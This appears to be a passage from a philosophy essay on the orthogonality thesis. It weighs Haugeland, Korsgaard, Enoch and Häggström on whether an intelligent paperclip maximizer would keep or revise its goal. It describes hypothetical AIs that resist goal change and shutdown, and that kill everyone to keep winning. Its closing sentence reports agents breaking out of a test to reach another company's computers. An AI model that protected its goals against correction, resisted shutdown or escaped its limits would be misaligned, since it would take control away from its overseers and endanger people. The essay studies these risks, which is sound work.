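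This argument confuses what makes caring possible with what a being cares about. A singer needs air, but she doesn't sing for the sake of air. Mortality may explain why anything is urgent for a person, but the urgent thing may be her child's safety, which parents have died for. Haugeland's own hero, the soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners, risks being shot himself to stay true to who he is. If continuing means remaining who one is, then the paperclip maker also wants to continue, as a maker of paperclips.

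Acting does require some continued existence, though not much. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that people can rationally decide to stop being agents, either for a night by falling asleep or for good, and need to remain agents only long enough to carry out the decision. Surviving much longer than that helps with most goals, but then survival is a means to those goals.

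Even if every intelligent being had to value its own survival above everything else, the paperclip maker could still turn the rest of the world into paperclips, stopping only when it had no material left except itself.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a *strong* orthogonality thesis, that more or less every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in any given environment, from a *weak* one, that more or less every combination is possible in some environment or other. A survival requirement would refute the strong thesis, because in some environments an agent could reach its goal only by dying. It would leave the weak thesis nearly intact, since one can usually imagine an environment in which the agent reaches the same goal and lives. The exceptions would be goals that consist in the agent's own destruction,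 and Bostrom's "more or less" already allows for these.

### Needing other people

Nobody builds a language or a science alone, and on Haugeland's account even a scientist who works only for her salary relies on committed colleagues. The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks morality can be derived from this kind of dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains, she starts from the fact that reasoning beings are limited, need one another, and have no instinct that coordinates them in advance. They can reason together only on principles that all of them could follow. A group can't coherently adopt a principle that destroys its members' ability to act, so O'Neill concludes that practical reasoning rules out harming, coercing and deceiving others.

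O'Neill is right that people can't all lie whenever it suits them, because nobody would believe anybody and the lies would stop working. But the maker doesn't need everyone to adopt its principle. A counterfeiter, for example, relies on other people to use genuine money. O'Neill could answer that the counterfeiter has no justification that the others could share. That may be what is wrong with him, but it doesn't make him less skilled at counterfeiting.

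Shared practices require some restraint. A chess player has to let her opponent move, and a physicist has to take a colleague's conflicting measurement seriously enough to check it. Both can do this while despising the other person, and neither has to show the same restraint toward people outside the practice.

The maker would decide how much restraint to show by arithmetic. Suppose a supplier delivers enough wire each year for 10 million clips. The maker could rob him once and get enough for 60 million, but the deliveries would end. If $p$ is the chance each year that the arrangement will last another year, the expected number of clips from honest trade, in millions, is

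$$10 + 10p + 10p^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ this is 100 million, so the maker trades. If the supplier is getting old and $p$ falls to 0.8, it is 50 million, so the maker robs him. Someone who respected the supplier would not consider robbing him on hearing that he might retire.

If O'Neill's argument were sound, it would limit how intelligent beings pursue their goals more than which goals they have. A paperclip maker could still want nothing but paperclips, as long as it bought its materials honestly. The argument would rule out goals that consist of harming or deceiving others, such as causing as much suffering as possible. It would also apply only to beings that need one another, and a machine that could staff a laboratory with copies of itself might not need anyone else.

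### Agents and shmagents

Christine Korsgaard, another Kantian, makes an argument that would apply even to a being that needed nobody. In Brown's reconstruction, people get many of their reasons from roles, such as soldier or parent. A soldier who asks whether she should take her role seriously judges it as a rational human being. Korsgaard infers that the soldier must value her own capacity for rational choice, which Korsgaard calls her *humanity*, and that to be consistent she must value it in everyone else. So anyone who values anything must value humanity. If this is right, the maker can't coherently value paperclips while treating people as obstacles to getting wire.

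Critics reply that something can be necessary for a thing's value without being valuable itself. A cure for malaria is valuable only because malaria exists, but nobody has to value malaria. Similarly, the maker couldn't value paperclips without its powers of reasoning, but it might regard those powers only as tools. Brown adds that even someone who had to value humanity could rank it below other commitments. The maker might sincerely regret harming each person and still keep going. The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that even a Caligula whose only aim was to maximize suffering could be perfectly coherent, whereas Korsgaard has to say that he is mistaken by his own standards, even if he never notices.

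Korsgaard's view is a form of *constitutivism*, which holds that the norms of reason or morality come from what it is to be an agent, much as the rules of chess come from what it is to play chess. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch imagines a being that is unmoved by this. It grants that it may not count as an agent, because it lacks an aim that every agent must have, but it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", something very like an agent without that aim. If being an agent includes respecting humanity, then the maker is a shmagent, and it can still run its factory.

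Constitutivists such as David Velleman reply that nobody can step outside agency the way a player can leave a chess game. Ferrero develops this reply. Someone who doubts whether to play chess can stop playing and think it over. But someone who asks why she should be an agent is asking for a reason, and asking for and weighing reasons is what agents do. So a shmagent who argues is really an agent. Ferrero accepts that truly indifferent beings could exist, but thinks that one that recited Enoch's speech would pose no more of a challenge than a parrot reciting it.

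Enoch was not persuaded, and argues in *Shmagency Revisited* that even if agency has norms built into it, those norms may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. Paakkunainen (2018) answers in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that agency could give agents genuine reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

This dispute is about whether the norms of agency have authority. A machine can keep pursuing its goal however the dispute is resolved, because it doesn't need a reason to be an agent in order to act. If it were brilliant at engineering, it would be dangerous even if it only parroted speech and its statements proved little.

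Ferrero also sees no reason to expect a being indifferent to the standards of agency to behave much like an agent, except by an extraordinary coincidence. He compares the idea to a joke in which a man explains the telegraph as a very long dog that barks in Boston when you pull its tail in Springfield, then says radio works the same way, but without the dog. The comparison doesn't help his argument much, because radio does the telegraph's job without the wire. The resemblance to an agent also needn't be a coincidence if engineers have built or trained a system to get the same results, as they did with chess programs.

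Constitutivists therefore face a difficult choice about how much agency requires. If it only requires choosing suitable means to one's ends, an effective paperclip maker must be an agent, but hardly any values follow. If it also requires respect for humanity, no agent could coherently make paperclips out of a world that people need. This second definition would greatly narrow the orthogonality thesis as a claim about agents, but would leave it unchanged as a claim about instrumental intelligence unless beings without this respect also planned and predicted less well.

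Velleman's own account builds rather little into agency. He thinks that agents aim to understand themselves, and so to do what makes sense to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the philosophers who think that the norms of practical reason may favour morality but don't require it. On his account, a being that understood itself as a maker of paperclips would find it intelligible to keep making them and puzzling to stop.

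## Whether a committed agent must be able to give up its goal

The imaginary paperclip maker will drop its theory of how wire bends if it finds a better one, because it makes fewer paperclips with a bad one. But would it ever consider whether to stop making paperclips? Haugeland thought that full responsibility includes facing the possibility of giving up a whole framework, as Bohr did when he suggested that energy might not be conserved.

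A standard optimizer protects its final goal rather than giving it up. It judges any change of goal by the goal it has now, so an optimizer that makes paperclips resists being switched to making stamps. Writers on AI risk call this tendency *goal integrity*.

Together, the two ideas suggest another argument against the optimizer:

1. Genuine intelligence requires readiness to give up one's deepest commitments if they fail.
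2. An optimizer with a fixed final goal is not ready to give up that goal.
3. So it is not genuinely intelligent.

Haugeland's examples of failure, however, are theories. Conservation of energy predicted how much heat the calorimeter should show, so a measurement could count against it. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible makes no predictions that a measurement could contradict.

Haugeland did want to apply the idea more widely. In Haugeland and Pagondiotis, he says that both kinds of responsibility belong to life in general as well as to science. He adds that the world eventually shows whether our skills, the design of our equipment and even "our sense of what is worth striving for" are sound. This is clear for skills, since a bad knitter ends up with a tangle, but Haugeland gives no example of the world showing that something was not worth striving for.

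### How a goal could fail

A goal may turn out to be impossible. Alchemists spent their lives trying to make gold from lead, and chemists eventually showed that their methods could not work. A person who learns this will probably give up, because she has other things to do with her life. An agent with only one final goal should devote everything it has to that goal, even if its chance of success is one in a million. If the chance fell to exactly zero, every action would score the same, and the agent would have no reason to do anything, including adopting a new goal. And the goal of making as many paperclips as possible can't be impossible, because there is always some largest number the agent can make.

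A goal could also turn out to make no sense. A chemist in 1770 might have devoted himself to collecting pure phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought escaped from burning things but that doesn't exist. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, uses outdated concepts like this one to argue that a learning machine's goal depends on its understanding of the world. A machine with the chemist's goal could take the words as he understood them, and the goal would be impossible. Or it could try to work out what he would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry. Totschnig compares this choice to the long dispute about how to interpret an old constitution.

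Even "paperclip" is less clear than it looks. The philosopher Steve Petersen asked whether an object shaped like a paperclip still counts as one if nobody could ever use it, because the machine has used up all the paper and people. A machine that decided such objects didn't count would leave at least part of the universe alone. Petersen thought the designers might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size without mentioning purpose. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. Physicists define the metre by how far light travels through a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, so anyone who uses the term relies on physicists' understanding of light, vacuum and time.

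These cases are the best reason to apply Haugeland's idea to goals, because in them a discovery about the world upsets a goal. But it does so only by upsetting a theory that the goal relied on, and much of the goal may survive. Rulers were still usable after physicists adopted the present definition of the metre in 1983. Similarly, a machine that decided something counts as a paperclip only if there is paper and someone to use it might keep one small office running and turn everything else into paperclips.

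People more often give up a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about. A woman devoted to her career may leave it when she realizes that her children hardly know her. This could never happen to the paperclip maker, because it cares about nothing else for its own sake. The only remaining possibility is that making paperclips is not worthwhile, whatever the maker thinks, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would realize this.

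### The foot soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon rely on something like that possibility. The usual argument that AI threatens human existence has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

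Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, some goals may be incompatible with a superintelligent mind as a whole, though any goal could be combined with its instrumental part.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon call the range of things an agent treats as relevant its *frame*, a word borrowed from the frame problem. They think general intelligence includes the ability to move between narrower and wider frames.

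AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human but never considers anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does. It works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would improve its play, and finally that killing everyone might be the safest way to keep winning. Müller and Cannon point out that this machine is dangerous only because it can consider things beyond the game. They ask why it would not also consider whether chess is worth all this.

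They then list the thoughts that a vastly improved AlphaGo could and could not have, according to the usual argument:

| Thoughts open to it | Thoughts closed to it |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I can't win if somebody turns me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | Dominating the world could cause suffering and violate people's rights. |
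| I should kill everyone, because that would help me win. | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. |
| | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. |
| | Stabbing someone hurts them, so I should avoid it, other things being equal. |
| | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
| | Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. |
| | Some goals are better than others. |
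| | The most utility overall is better than the least. |

Müller and Cannon think the line between the two columns is arbitrary. But the right-hand column mixes very different thoughts. The thought that domination would cause suffering is partly a prediction, and a machine planning to dominate the world would need to make it, because people who are suffering tend to resist. A machine might also prefer consistent goals because they help it win. The usual argument doesn't have to exclude these thoughts. It only has to exclude acting on considerations that don't serve the machine's goal, such as keeping a promise when this doesn't improve its chances of winning at Go.

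The example of the general doesn't help them much either. However far she widens her view, she is still asking what will win the war, and losing a battle is one of her means of winning it. To question the war itself, she would need another standard, such as how many people it kills. She can learn from a better view of the battlefield how many people will die, but not how much their deaths should matter to her.

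### Häggström's four possibilities

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within a few months. Müller and Cannon had listed four reasons why a superintelligence might never exchange a silly goal for a better one, and rejected them all because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes through the four:

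| Would a superintelligence... | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| be able to reflect on its final goal? | Yes, by the definition of superintelligence |
| actually do so? | Sometimes, though how often may depend on its design |
| change the goal as a result? | Rarely or never, except in special dealings with other agents |
| act on a changed goal? | Yes, because its goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

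His argument for the third answer is based on goal integrity. If something prompts a paperclip maximizer to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, the maximizer needs a criterion for "better". Its goal is still to make paperclips, so the criterion is which goal would lead to more of them, and that is usually the goal it already has.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't realize that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

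This answer makes goal integrity true partly by definition. One could equally say that the woman who left her career had only ever wanted to pursue it until she noticed something more important. Even if that is true, we still wouldn't know whether a very intelligent machine would be more like her or the maximizer.

Häggström describes one case in which a paperclip maximizer would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal. Häggström adds that it might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice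 intended partly to protect agents from this sort of blackmail.

An optimizer can therefore give up its final goal, so the second line of the argument is not strictly true. But Haugeland had in mind the kind of readiness Bohr showed when he was prepared to give up conservation of energy because it seemed to have failed. The maximizer gives up its goal for the sake of paperclips, without finding anything wrong with making them.

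### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

A more recent dispute is over whether rationality requires goal integrity at all. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual case for goal integrity relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating means-rationality, because by the time it stops taking the means to that goal, it no longer has the goal.

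In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. Southan and his co-authors hold that she can leave the button alone without being irrational, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be.

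Other commenters express the disagreement as a choice between two sums:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world on day $t$. $V_0$ scores it by the goal the agent has today, and $V_t$ by the goal the agent has on day $t$. Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips or 100 stamps a day for ten days, and scores one point for each item of the kind it currently wants. If it changes its goal from paperclips to stamps after the first day, the left-hand sum falls from 1,000 to 100, so a machine that maximizes this sum resists the change. The right-hand sum is 1,000 either way. One commenter points out that a machine maximizing the right-hand sum would want to give itself very easy goals immediately.

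The answer seems to depend on what the agent wants. Someone who plans to eat cake tomorrow usually wants it only if she still feels like it, so she loses nothing if the desire disappears overnight. Southan and his co-authors are right about goals like hers. But Marian wants a blue wall tomorrow even if she stops wanting one, and the paperclip maximizer wants paperclips in the same way. The critic is right about them. Southan's claim is also fairly modest, since he agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that a machine might protect its goal for other reasons.

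*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020), a computer scientist's commentary on Totschnig, raises a more practical doubt. An agent can be sure of protecting its goal only if it can perfectly predict the effects of its actions, and no agent can. A real machine might change its goal by mistake, or save time by choosing an action that seems good enough even if it alters the goal. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to make a machine's goal permanent. But losing a goal through a miscalculation is not what Haugeland meant by taking responsibility for it.

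### Steadfast or stuck?

Häggström also answers the objection that some thoughts are closed to the Go machine. A thought can be accessible in the weak sense that the machine can consider it, or in the strong sense that the machine can come to accept it. He agrees that a superintelligence could consider anything a person can, but greater intelligence makes some thoughts less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false.

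He thinks the badness of killing everyone, other things being equal, is like the green cheese for a machine that cares only about Go. To such a machine, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero if it doesn't change the number of wins.

This reading would be strange, since a superintelligent machine would know that people who call killing bad are not talking about Go. Häggström also considers meanings that don't depend on the machine's goal. "Bad" could mean that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could agree with both statements and carry on, because it cares about neither the commandments nor the total. It would understand ethics without accepting it, as an atheist historian understands a religion, perhaps better than most believers do.

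Häggström suggests that our readiness to change goals is a sign of confusion, not of greater intelligence. People try one aim after another because they don't know what they ultimately want, and this makes them easy to influence. A superintelligence that stuck to its goal of making paperclips would show "steadfastness and resolution". He thinks one of the closest human parallels to such a machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose of heroin.

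The addict is an odd example of steadfastness, because we usually praise people as steadfast when they could have given in. Haugeland's soldier could have shot the prisoners, whereas an addict is the standard case of someone who can't stop. But Häggström's argument works even if a rigid agent doesn't deserve that praise, as long as it is no worse at getting what it wants, and addicts can be very resourceful.

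A better example for his purposes would be the father who refuses a pill that would end his love for his daughter. Nobody would think him less intelligent for refusing, and if he were a physicist, he might still be ready to abandon any theory in physics. So a person can be ready to give up a theory that fails without being ready to give up what they ultimately care about.

Haugeland might answer that the father can at least ask whether he is right to care so much. That requires less than being able to give up the goal, and Häggström already grants that a superintelligence could do it. The father would answer the question partly on the basis of his love for his daughter, much as the maximizer would judge its goal by the number of paperclips.

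### Can ends be mistaken?

Häggström admits that most of his reasoning would fail if three views were all true. These are *moral realism*, the view that there are objective moral truths; what he calls *moral cognitivism*, the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them; and *moral internalism*, the view that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three are true, an intelligent enough paperclip maximizer would discover that it ought to do something else and then do it. He also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because he assumed that a superintelligence could have a stable goal of making paperclips.

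He is sceptical of the Tall Order, and philosophers dispute each part of it. Internalism is particularly hard to reconcile with ordinary life, because people who sincerely believe they should give more to charity often don't.

Müller and Cannon consider the opposite view, that no goal is really better than any other. They think its defenders could call human extinction a risk only by their own ethics, and would have nothing to discuss with someone who welcomed extinction. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day. He is right that such arguments are possible. Two neighbours can argue usefully about a new road without any objective truth about what towns are for, because they both want a quiet town. But if there is no moral truth, someone arguing with the paperclip maximizer would soon have no shared concern to appeal to.

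Müller and Cannon also discuss a machine that sees that its goal is wrong but has no motivation to act differently. They ask whether such a machine is possible, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be dangerous. But a machine with no moral motivation could still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

Totschnig thinks that a general AI would question its goal even if no one argued with it. It would understand that a goal is pointless unless it serves some value, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, but Totschnig expects the AI to change its original goal whichever view is right.

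This assumes that a machine that understands how people justify goals would demand a justification for its own. Justifications also have to stop somewhere. Someone who wants to avoid pain doesn't need a further reason, and the maximizer might treat making paperclips the same way. If values come from the agent's own will, it is especially unclear why the maximizer would choose anything else.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It calls stories about paperclip maximizers highly unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, and what the organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well explain why animals have the values they do. But foxes and rabbits have different needs, and neither questions whether food is worth having. The evolutionary argument therefore doesn't show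 that intelligence leads an agent to question its goals, or that an engineer couldn't build a machine with a different goal.

Müller and Cannon's argument therefore assumes that goals can be mistaken, that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity can discover such a mistake, and that discovering it would change what the machine does. Häggström's reply works if any one of these assumptions is false, even if only for some of the machines that people might build. The argument against the optimizer needs the same assumptions if Haugeland's idea is to apply to final goals. It must also show that a machine that missed the mistake would lack intelligence, not just goodness.

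Even if all of these assumptions are true, people might not be safe. Häggström points to Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into *hedonium*, the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are much less efficient than that, so the machine would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people kept the Milky Way and about a hundred billion other galaxies became hedonium. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it.

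Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström that one could picture an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, while every path ends at the same point if the Tall Order is right. The path might also never settle, or there could be a limited number of resting points, in which case designers should start the AI near a good one. Haugeland's idea would imply only that the agent can change its goals. A machine that was ready to give up paperclips might be just as ready to give up protecting people. Totschnig accepts this consequence, and thinks that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under our control are unfounded.

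Häggström concludes that doubt about ethics lowers the probability of catastrophe but doesn't eliminate it. For illustration, the risk might be 20% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. A 30% chance that it is true would then reduce the overall risk to 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. In 2021, he put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

Müller and Cannon still warn that purely instrumental systems could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use them badly. They don't think this danger comes from superintelligence, and they expect controlling it to be a very different problem from controlling a superintelligence. How different depends on how far a system can widen its frame without questioning its goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test and reached another company's computers while still pursuing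 a score.
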